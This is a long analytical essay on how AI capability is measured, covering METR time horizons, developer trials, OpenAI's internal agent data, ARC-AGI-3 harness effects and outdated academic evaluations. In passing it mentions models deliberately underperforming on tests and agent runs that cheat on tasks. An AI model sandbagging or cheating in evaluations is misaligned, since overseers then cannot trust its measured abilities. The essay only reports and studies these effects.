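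Models may also do unusually well on METR's suite because of how developers train them. Part of that training is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This is easiest when a program can check the answer, and METR chose tasks that can be checked this way. Time horizons could therefore rise faster than ability at work where success is hard to define.

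By 2026 METR also needed harder tasks. It had none longer than 30 hours, and in May it began warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. On 20 November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), with evidence on how well public models do work relevant to AI research. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones and tasks that were more open-ended, and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's earlier plot. At that rate horizons grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

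Models did worse on the tasks that required judgment. In one, they designed new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers rated. In another, they scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Newsroom America, summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. It also says newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach "borderline above the bar" on this work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These two statements are hard to reconcile. The ratings are more informative because they allow a comparison over time. They suggest real improvement from a low start, but a change between two verbal grades can't be converted into a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such work to remain hard to establish.

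METR's reviews of individual models show the same contrast. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks instead of a single time horizon. The tasks included a restricted version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and a set of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because of its speedrun results, but still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. Anthropic could edit both summaries before METR signed off on them.

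Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one number.

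## Field trials and company records of AI at work

Timed test suites use tasks that someone wrote or picked for testing. To find out how AI does on work that needed doing anyway, researchers can run field trials, in which people do their ordinary jobs with and without AI. They can also study AI companies' records of how their own staff use agents.

### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR recruited 16 experienced developers, who supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they already worked on. METR randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. Afterwards, the developers believed that AI had cut their time by 20%.

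This was hard to reconcile with test results, because models at the time could already finish many programming tasks that take a person an hour. To investigate, METR (2025) gave an agent 18 issues (bug reports and requests) from two of the trial's projects, one with 8 million lines of code and the other with 100,000. METR scored the agent's work with the tests the projects' developers had written for their own solutions, and then by hand. The agent often got the core functionality working but left code that a maintainer couldn't merge as it stood. Checking and repairing such code can easily use up the time the agent saved.

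METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All 16 developers, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten returning developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
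| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the newer intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and by more than these figures suggest, because the trial was missing the people and tasks AI helps most.

Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some people too. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it.

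Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would cut the time for three of them by 60% and make no difference to the other seven, so the true saving is 18%. If the developer withholds those three tasks, the trial will measure no saving. METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the bias, but the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI.

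Some developers were also less likely to finish a task if it had been randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the remaining tasks would make working without AI look faster than it is. Other errors could raise or lower the estimated time savings. Developers who ran several agents at once often did unrelated work while they waited, and found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Some chose different tasks because they had an agent, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the time saved may not match the value gained.

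The change from 19% slower to 18% faster isn't a reliable measure of progress, because the first figure covers everyone in the original trial and the second covers only the ten who were willing to come back. METR calls its new data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speed-up has grown.

### How far self-reports can be off

If trials are becoming impractical, researchers could instead ask people how much AI helps them. METR's first trial gives a rough idea of how wrong the answers can be. The developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they took 1.19 times as long, so they were off by a factor of about 1.5. A developer with the same bias who reports working 50% faster is working at about the normal speed.

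In a survey of 101 people that OpenAI published in November 2026, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the best coding agents. If a team could lose 40% of its members and still do as much work, the agents must make each remaining person about 1.67 times as productive. Dividing that by METR's factor of 1.5 leaves a gain of about 12%.

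That correction shouldn't be taken literally, because METR's factor comes from 16 people who used weaker tools, and OpenAI's researchers have had far more practice with agents. But the true gain could be anywhere in a wide range, and survey answers can't narrow that range without a measurement to check them against.

### Freelance projects judged by a client's standard

The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety launched in late 2025, tests whether an agent can do a whole paid job, a harder standard than saving a developer time. Its 240 projects come from freelance platforms such as Upwork and include video editing, architecture, data analysis, jewellery design and game development. Evaluators compare the agent's work with a human freelancer's and judge whether a client would pay for it. In HCAMag's *Your AI agent isn’t as capable as you think, research finds* (2026),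 Udari Madhushani Sehwag of Scale AI gives the example of a window design, which nobody will pay for if the dimensions are wrong, however attractive it looks.

The best agent at launch met the standard on 2.5% of the projects. By mid-2026 the best score was 4.17%, from Claude Opus 4.6. METR had estimated that the same model had a 50% chance of finishing software tasks of about 12 hours. The two results are compatible because most of the freelance work isn't software and no program can check it. Sehwag says that agents often complete parts of a project but can't reliably put the whole together. Agents did better on logos and other images, which evaluators sometimes preferred to the human versions.

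Sehwag sees little progress in these scores and doesn't expect a rapid jump. But the rise from 2.5% to 4.17% is an increase from six to ten of the 240 projects in about half a year. At that rate, the number would double every eight months, which is close to the long-run trend in METR's time horizons. With so few successes, the scores fit both a plateau and exponential growth from a very low start. They also predate the models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have released since September.

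### OpenAI's automated intern

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal, set the previous autumn, of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can do clearly specified research work "under human direction", including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include a success rate, and "under human direction" could include a lot of help. OpenAI reports in the same post that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention.

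An AI agent reviewed researchers' requests and judged whether the coding agents had succeeded. OpenAI sorted the tasks by how long a person would have taken. The measurements, which OpenAI calls preliminary, exclude cases where the outcome was unclear.

Press coverage made the agents sound slightly more advanced. Fortune (2026) described the tasks as taking *agents* four to eight hours. It also reported that several teams had stopped holding help sessions for researchers because agents now handled the problems, whereas OpenAI said that attendance had fallen at several teams' sessions and one team had stopped holding them.

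OpenAI released more detailed figures on 18 November in a sequel, also called *Research acceleration* (2026). They cover tasks that agents completed with no human intervention:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The September announcement and the November figures can both be true, because human interns also ask questions and aren't expected to work for days without help. But anyone who took "research intern" to mean a system that can be left to do a day's work alone would be wrong about two times in three.

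Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that, between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. The short summary published with Udinmwen's TechRadar article (2026) presented the second figure as a 75% failure rate. This overstates failure, because the 75% can include tasks that an agent finished after someone stepped in.

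OpenAI's other numbers measure how much its researchers use agents. In October the median researcher's daily use would have cost $2,400 at the prices customers pay, and agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) notes that running time measures activity and is a poor guide to the quality of the output. In interviews, researchers complained about the agents' judgment and "AI slop". When OpenAI asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, the researchers credited people with them, but they said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

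Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's own AI research. It reports that some parts of the work are becoming automated but that people remain involved. Google also published data on its agents' internal work in the Gemini 4 Argon model card, a document that accompanies the model.

### Naam's comparison

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, used both companies' data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he had already questioned the idea that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

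The November calculation compares two time horizons, each the length of task that a company's AI completes 80% of the time. The first is for the company's internal tasks, and Naam's figures imply that it was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The second is the horizon that METR's tests would be expected to give for the same models, which Naam estimated from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the internal one at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google, which implies benchmark horizons of about 6.6 and 6.2 hours.

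Naam also gives much larger ratios, 133 and 177, which compare the internal horizons with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the most capable models of 1 September. These ratios are less useful for judging benchmarks because they compare different models.

Fitting METR's curve to the two bands in the table above gives a rough check on the internal figure for OpenAI. The fit assumes that every task in a band has the band's midpoint length on a logarithmic scale, about 2.8 and 5.7 hours respectively.

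| Month | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The October result of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12. But agents succeeded on no more than 46% of tasks in either band, so calculating an 80% horizon from these bands requires extrapolating the curve to much shorter tasks. Data on such tasks would make the estimate more reliable.

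The same calculation casts doubt on a second claim, that internal horizons are growing much more slowly than benchmark ones. Naam makes this claim about the 80% horizon between June and October. From March to October, the 80% horizon in the table barely grew, but the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months. This isn't far from the four-month doubling time in METR's earlier tests. The rates differ because the odds of success improved more on the longer tasks, which makes the fitted curve shallower and holds the 80% horizon down.

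### Impossible tasks and the choice of what to delegate

Naam's addendum lists "impossible tasks" among the objections critics raised. People had completed most of METR's tasks before any agent tried them, but nobody screens the requests researchers type at work. Some can't be fulfilled because the data are missing or the idea is wrong. An agent will fail these however capable it is. If they make up more than a fifth of the requests at every length, it can't reach an 80% success rate at any length.

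The next table shows roughly how much this might matter at OpenAI. It gives the October horizon recalculated without the impossible tasks, assuming they made up the same share of both bands. The last column divides Naam's benchmark estimate of 6.6 hours by the recalculated horizon.

| Share of tasks that were impossible | Success on the rest, 2–4 hours | Success on the rest, 4–8 hours | 80% horizon | Benchmark ÷ internal |
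|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 35% | 16 minutes | 24 |
| 15% | 54% | 41% | 33 minutes | 12 |
| 30% | 66% | 50% | 1 hour 17 minutes | 5 |
| 50% | 92% | 70% | 4 hours 28 minutes | 1.5 |

If a modest share of the tasks were impossible, that would account for half the gap. Impossible tasks could account for all of it only if they made up more than half of what OpenAI's researchers ask for, which is hard to believe because these researchers do this work professionally.

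An agent can sometimes do a vague task well by working out what the person wanted. If it guesses wrong and the researcher corrects it, the task no longer counts as an unassisted success. This is a real limit on usable capability, since much paid work starts with a vague request. It also fits METR's November finding that models did worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America notes that choosing a new research direction, for example, is hard to train for because success is slow to confirm. A benchmark of precise tasks will miss this weakness, so vague requests help to explain Naam's gap without showing that it is an error.

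Researchers also change what they delegate, which makes the trend in success rates hard to interpret. They may learn which jobs agents are good at and hand over more of those. Suppose half of a team's requests are for monitoring training runs and half are for the code that runs finished models. With OpenAI's success rates of 79% and 25%, the average is 52%. If monitoring rises to 70% of the requests, the average rises to 63%, even though the agents haven't improved.

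Delegation can also lower success rates, because people who find that agents handle easy jobs well try harder ones. In a separate study of Codex, OpenAI found that users moved to longer and more difficult tasks as the tool improved, and that by May 2026 more than 70% had asked for something that would take a person over an hour. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, because a three-hour task can be routine or very difficult. OpenAI warns that its figures don't isolate changes in capability. Since the two effects work in opposite directions, the true improvement could be larger or smaller than the rise from 23% to 46%.

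### The benchmark side of the ratio

The ECI conversion is probably the weakest step in Naam's calculation. It is fitted to models that have both an ECI score and a horizon from METR, and the longest horizons are the least certain. Cotra attributes the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to a nearly saturated test suite, in which the model passed so many tasks that few were left to show its limit. A conversion fitted to such data can't give a precise horizon for an even stronger model.

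METR's direct measurement of an OpenAI model gives a smaller gap. In June, METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours. For earlier models, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which would put Sol's 80% horizon at about 2.3 hours, or 11 times Naam's 12 minutes. OpenAI's researchers had newer models by October, and if the benchmark horizon had doubled by then, the gap would be about 23-fold.

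This estimate is fragile too. It uses METR's standard rule of counting cheating runs as failures, and leaving those runs out would raise Sol's ratio from 11 to about 70.

METR and OpenAI also measure human time differently. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of Kwa and colleagues' paper, specifies that METR's times are for newcomers to the task. If OpenAI's times are for researchers who know the project well, its records will show a shorter time for the same job. A job that takes an insider 12 minutes might take a newcomer 36, and that difference alone would reduce a ratio from 33 to 11.

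Naam calculated the ratios of 33 and 41 for OpenAI's and Google's own models, so they can't be explained by Anthropic being far ahead of the other companies, as some critics suggested it might be. A weak model at Google doesn't seem to be the explanation either, because Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives that model the same score as GPT-6 Astra on its index of benchmarks. If Anthropic is ahead, though, agents somewhere may already be able to do much longer real tasks than OpenAI's and Google's figures suggest.

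Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February, which is some evidence of rapid progress. The Rundown AI explains that "led" means Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, and that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. The estimate is a share of working time, so it cannot be converted into a success rate or a horizon.

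In an outside assessment in November, METR found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their earlier rate (interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, concluded from it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Benchmarks already cover this kind of task, so the improvement doesn't show whether Anthropic's agents have a smaller gap on messy work. Naam complains, with some justification, that Anthropic hasn't published data as detailed as OpenAI's and had METR redact the most compelling evidence.

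The replies shrink Naam's gap a good deal but don't remove it. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, the internal 80% horizon would be about 33 minutes. METR's standard measurement of Sol gives a range of 2.3 to 4.5 hours, about four to eight times as long. Differences in how the two sides count human time could lower that ratio further, while treating cheating more leniently would raise it.

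### What trials and records can each establish

A randomised trial can show whether AI caused a change in how long people take, because random assignment makes the tasks done with AI and those done without it alike on average, provided people submit their tasks honestly and finish them. METR is considering several ways to restore that condition. Shorter and better-paid experiments might persuade more people to work without AI. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop them from withholding any, but those tasks might not resemble the work they would have chosen. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would reduce selection among tasks, but it would put off more developers, and the trial would need more of them to detect an effect of the same size.

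Company records have no comparison group. OpenAI can count how often an agent finished a job without help, but it can't tell from those records how long the researcher would have taken alone, or whether anyone would have done the job without the agent. Experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August, for example, but the company notes that its computing power had also grown significantly. However, company records are current and cover work that the staff needed done. They can also reveal differences between types of work that a trial with a few dozen people would miss, such as between monitoring training runs and writing the code that serves finished models.

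OpenAI wants the law to require AI companies to publicly track how far AI is speeding up their research. Such records would be much more informative if the companies saved a random sample of past requests and gave the same ones to each new model. The tasks would then stay the same, so a rise in the success rate would reflect better agents. People could also attempt part of the sample, to find out which requests were impossible and how long the others take a person.

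## Tests that understate what a model can do

An agent that completes a task without cheating or having seen the answer is able to do that task, but if it fails, it may lack the ability or the tester may not have given it what it needed. A score on a sound test is a *lower bound* on ability, because a tester who puts more effort into elicitation may get a higher score from the same model.

Testers can miss abilities in several ways. A vague prompt may leave out something the task requires. The harness may discard information that the model needs later, or a tight token limit may cut off an attempt that was going well. The tester may withhold a tool that users have, such as the ability to run code. The tester may also allow only one attempt, where a programmer would get comments and revise, a limitation METR acknowledged in its study with maintainers. Safety training can make a model refuse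 a task, which counts as a failure even if different wording would have avoided the refusal. The tested model may also be older and less capable than current ones. A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case more tools and tokens may not raise its score.

Researchers measure how much one of these matters by changing it while keeping the model the same. Some of the clearest recent results come from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games.

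### One model in three harnesses

*ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark of games for the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit. The model is not told the rules or the goal. At each turn it receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, and it has to learn how each game works by trying actions. The score depends on how many actions the model uses. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, and a model scores 100% if it finishes every level in no more actions than the baseline.

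In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the unpublished games that ARC Prize uses for official results, and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI examined the model's attempts and, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), attributed much of the shortfall to the harness. After every action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and some brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part.

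OpenAI reran the public games with two settings changed. It kept the model's reasoning from one move to the next, and it summarised old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI doesn't give a score for each change alone, so the contribution of each is unknown.

*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues) describes Schema, a harness built by an outside team. Schema has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened so far, and use the program to plan. With it, the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 95.35% on the public games. The score is somewhat inflated, because the team reran any game that scored below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result, but that can't explain a rise of 82 points.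 It would have been wrong to conclude from the 13.3% that GPT-5.6 Sol couldn't learn an unfamiliar game.

### The two scores of GPT-6.2 Astra

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes the two harnesses that ARC Prize now uses to test models. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and carries forward only the notes that the model selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses each developer's own features for managing context, which for OpenAI's models means keeping the hidden reasoning between requests and compacting long conversations. By default, ARC Prize doesn't let models run code in its tests.

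OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, scored 70.3% in the Standard harness and 100% in the Provider Adapter, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. Other leading models show gaps too:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% | 16.5 points |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% | 29.7 points |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% | 37.2 points |
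| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% | 47.7 points |

The figures for Claude Fable 5.2 are less certain than the others. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026) gives 79% for the Standard harness. The 97.7% is from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't name the harness. A score so far above 81.2% presumably comes from the Provider Adapter. If so, Claude leads in one harness and GPT-6.2 Astra in the other.

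The 100% score is the better guide for a firm that plans to use GPT-6.2 Astra in ChatGPT or Codex, because OpenAI's own products manage context in much the same way. A firm whose software sends requests to several companies' models, and keeps only their visible notes, is likely to get a result closer to the 70.3%. Both scores are for puzzle games, so they show how much the choice of software could matter, not how often the model will succeed at the firm's own work.

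Someone assessing the risk of misuse needs the 100% score, regardless of what software most customers have, because a person who wants to misuse the model can choose the better harness. Safety rules may require developers to test at that level. Even the 100% score could understate the model's ability at such games, because 100% is the maximum and the model had no code tools.

The Standard score is meant for comparing models. When OpenAI published its July results, ARC Prize replied that it leaves out provider-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. That aim is reasonable, but identical conditions don't affect all models equally. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning throughout a conversation, so a harness that drops it removes something they rely on. The differences in the table range from 16.5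 to 47.7 points, which suggests that the Standard harness holds some models back much more than others.

Comparing scores from different harnesses also distorts estimates of the rate of progress. ARC Prize's results table lists GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in July and GPT-6 at 99.95% in September, an apparent gain of 92 points in under two months. In the Standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. Assuming that harness didn't change over the summer, about 55 of the 92 points came from a better model and 37 from a better harness. The headline of The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* therefore overstates the harness's role.

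### Spending more on each attempt

ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The table gives each run's score and its cost at retail prices.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
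| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45 points in the Standard harness but less than one in the Provider Adapter, because the model was already close to the top there. Testers therefore can't assume that the effect of reasoning effort measured in one harness will be the same in another. Small differences in the table mean little, since ARC Prize runs each test once. The dip at low effort in the Standard column is harder to dismiss as chance, and ARC Prize doesn't explain it.

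More reasoning also made most of the runs cheaper, probably because a model that reasons longer before a move makes fewer useless moves, and each move costs money. A tester who chose low effort to save money would have paid $12,000 more than at maximum effort and got a much worse score.

Other experiments increase total spending. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier set of puzzles, within a $10,000 limit on computing. With 172 times as much computing it scored 87.5%, according to a statement by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet reproduced in Willison (2024). That is about 7.4 doublings, so each doubling added 1.6 points on average. Few buyers would pay that much for 12 points, but the share of puzzles that o3 failed fell by almost half, from 24.3% to 12.5%, and a well-funded attacker who needs only one success might think that worth the price.

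Spending limits can hide what a model is able to do, and readers can't allow for a limit they don't know about. ARC Prize's written policy caps official runs at $10,000. All twelve GPT-6 Astra runs cost more than that, and the cheapest cost over $17,000. If ARC Prize had stopped them at the cap, the model would probably have left games unfinished and scored lower.

### From a fixed multiplier to particular set-ups

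*AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson et al., 2023) is a well-known early estimate of such gains. It reviews techniques that developers add after a model's initial training, including better prompts, tools and harnesses, and estimates how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some to more than a twentyfold increase. Where a technique required further training, this typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training run.

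The later experiments suggest that no single multiplier fits every case. The gain from a technique depends on the model and on what the tester has already fixed, as the results for reasoning effort show. Gains can also overlap, so multiplying Davidson and colleagues' factors would exaggerate their combined effect.

It is also unsettled whether elicitation matters more than having a newer model. According to *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), METR found in 2024 that elicitation mattered much more on certain agent tasks. On ARC-AGI-3, the answer depends on the harness. Schema added 82 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, OpenAI's two settings added 25, and moving from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra added 55 in the Standard harness.

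Some techniques are also no longer optional. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately and to keep that reasoning, and its products work the same way. A tester who leaves out such a feature is measuring an incomplete product rather than a plain model.

### Does heavy elicitation measure the engineers?

A high score from an elaborate harness may depend heavily on the work of the people who built it. In *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026), a system based on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model, scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition. It ran for nine hours on a single graphics card with no internet access. The score is higher than GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3% in the Standard harness, though the competition uses different games from the official test, and it does not show that the Qwen model is more capable than Astra.

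Frieder attributes the result to many design choices rather than any single component. The agents follow a procedure devised by engineers. They test guesses about a game's rules with short bursts of moves, then record in files which rules they have confirmed and which they have ruled out. One of the selected submissions also used a model that had been trained further, so part of the work went into changing the model itself.

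Schema raises the same problem, because its designers told the model to work like a physicist, though it still had to work out the rules of each game itself. In another harness, PRO-LONG, GPT-6 Astra could run code and did much of the engineering. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then one for combat and another to predict patrols. ARC Prize treats the PRO-LONG results as the combined performance of the model and its tools, which seems right, but the model had made many of those tools.

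The general features of a harness often reach users soon. OpenAI's two settings were already standard in ChatGPT and Codex when GPT-5.6 Sol got its low official score. All the winning systems in this year's ARC Prize competition are open source and run offline, so anyone with suitable hardware can use them. New models can also make special engineering unnecessary. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95.35% with Schema in the summer, and in September GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% with ordinary context management, although on a different set of games. Forecasters can treat a heavily elicited score as a hint of what ordinary users may get from a later model.

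The reply is weaker when a harness suits only one kind of task. An insurer can't process claims with software designed for grid puzzles, and it may have nobody who could build an equivalent for claims. Testers can check for this by running the harness unchanged on tasks its designers haven't seen. ARC Prize does something similar with outside submissions. It accepts a new ARC-AGI-3 score only if the results on public and unpublished games are within 15 points of each other.

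It would also help if testers reported who built the harness, how long it took and whether the builders had seen the tasks. A buyer could then compare that effort with what its own staff could manage, and a risk assessor could compare it with the skill of a plausible attacker. The objection is much weaker if the attacker is capable, because a capable attacker also has engineers.

### Old models and claims about what AI cannot do

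Academic studies often test models that are out of date. Gringras and Salahshoor found 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. In 12,668 cases, they could compare the tested model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with that of the best model available to the public at the time of the test. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year.

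Claude Opus 4.5 scored 7.9 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released nine months earlier, in 2025. At that pace, the 10.45-point gap is about a year of progress. Part of the gap comes from researchers choosing a smaller, cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family was already available.

The 10.45 figure may be too high. Most papers don't say when their tests were run, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the dates. If an estimate is too late, the model is compared with rivals released after the test. Among the 746 papers that state the date and include a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points, or about four months at the same pace. That figure could be too low for the literature as a whole, because researchers who record their dates may also take more care to test good models. Both figures leave out the months or years between the test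 and when someone reads the paper.

Papers also tend to omit how the model was run. Only 21.2% of the full-text articles on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was on or off. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general. They give the hypothetical example of a study that tests GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, without reasoning, tools or web search, and concludes that language models fail at clinical diagnosis. A news report then announces that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads it has no way of knowing that the study tested only a small model without these features.

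To illustrate how such choices could compound, Gringras and Salahshoor suppose that nine aspects of a test each preserve 90% of what a model can do. Together they would preserve only 39%. That figure shouldn't serve as a correction factor, because it assumes that the nine effects are independent. Several of the factors in their worked example also come from comparisons in which both the model and the setting changed.

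They didn't repeat any of the tests on newer models, so they haven't shown that any particular conclusion is wrong. Some reported failures would surely persist. For example, the leading models of mid-2026 still did badly at tracking changes through very long texts.

The lag affects negative claims far more than positive ones. Today's leading models can very probably pass a sound test that GPT-4o passed in 2024. But a failure by GPT-4o is evidence about that model with those prompts, tools and settings, and only weak evidence about what AI can do now. Before relying on a published failure, a reader should look up the model, the test date and the settings, then try a few of the tasks on a current model with the tools that users have.

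## Past forecasts compared with what happened

People will expect practical results too early if they take an impressive demonstration at face value, and too late if they dismiss it. Forecasts that gave a date let us check which mistake people made and how large it was.

### Driverless cars

In a 2007 competition, driverless cars drove through a mock city among other cars, some driven by people. By 2010 Google had prototypes on public roads, with a person behind the wheel to take over in tricky situations. The writer Ryan Avent thought his infant daughter would never need to learn to drive, because driverless cars would be ready before she turned 16 in 2026. The journalist Timothy Lee bet him $500 that they wouldn't be ready by then.

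*A Bet* (Lee, 2010) set out the terms of Avent's bet on driverless cars. Avent would win if, on his daughter's 16th birthday, someone without a licence could get into a driverless car in Washington, DC, give an address in Philadelphia and sleep until the car arrived. The car had to be generally available, to buy or as a taxi, and nobody could help guide it, on board or remotely. The bet came due in March 2026, and Avent lost (Lee, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, 2026).

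Lee had expected regulators to delay approval of self-driving cars beyond 2026 even if everything else went well. Lee and Ball said in *AI Summer* that he was right for the wrong reasons, because logistics and many rare situations slowed the industry more than regulation did. That judgment is slightly harsh, since the first reason he gave in 2010 was that the cars would struggle with fog, ice and other difficult conditions.

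His wider forecast was too pessimistic, though. He doubted that consumers would have driverless cars before the 2030s, and a taxi counted under the terms of the bet. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (Hong, 2026). That was more than three times as many as the year before, and by October 2026 Waymo operated in 15 US cities. It opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, so Avent would have won with five years to spare if the bet had been about a taxi ride across that city.

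The bet's trip from Washington to Philadelphia is still a demanding test. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier. But from July to September, Waymo's remote staff helped its cars about 4 times per 100 rides, or 4.9 times per 1,000 miles. At that rate, a car would need help an average of 0.7 times on the roughly 140-mile trip, which could break the bet's rule against remote guidance. The rate on a long freeway trip may be quite different, and Waymo had suspended all freeway driving for more than two months before resuming at the end of July.

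The service also seems expensive to run. Nearly half of the miles in Hubbard's data were driven without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, though those figures also cover other businesses.

### Radiology and cancer treatment

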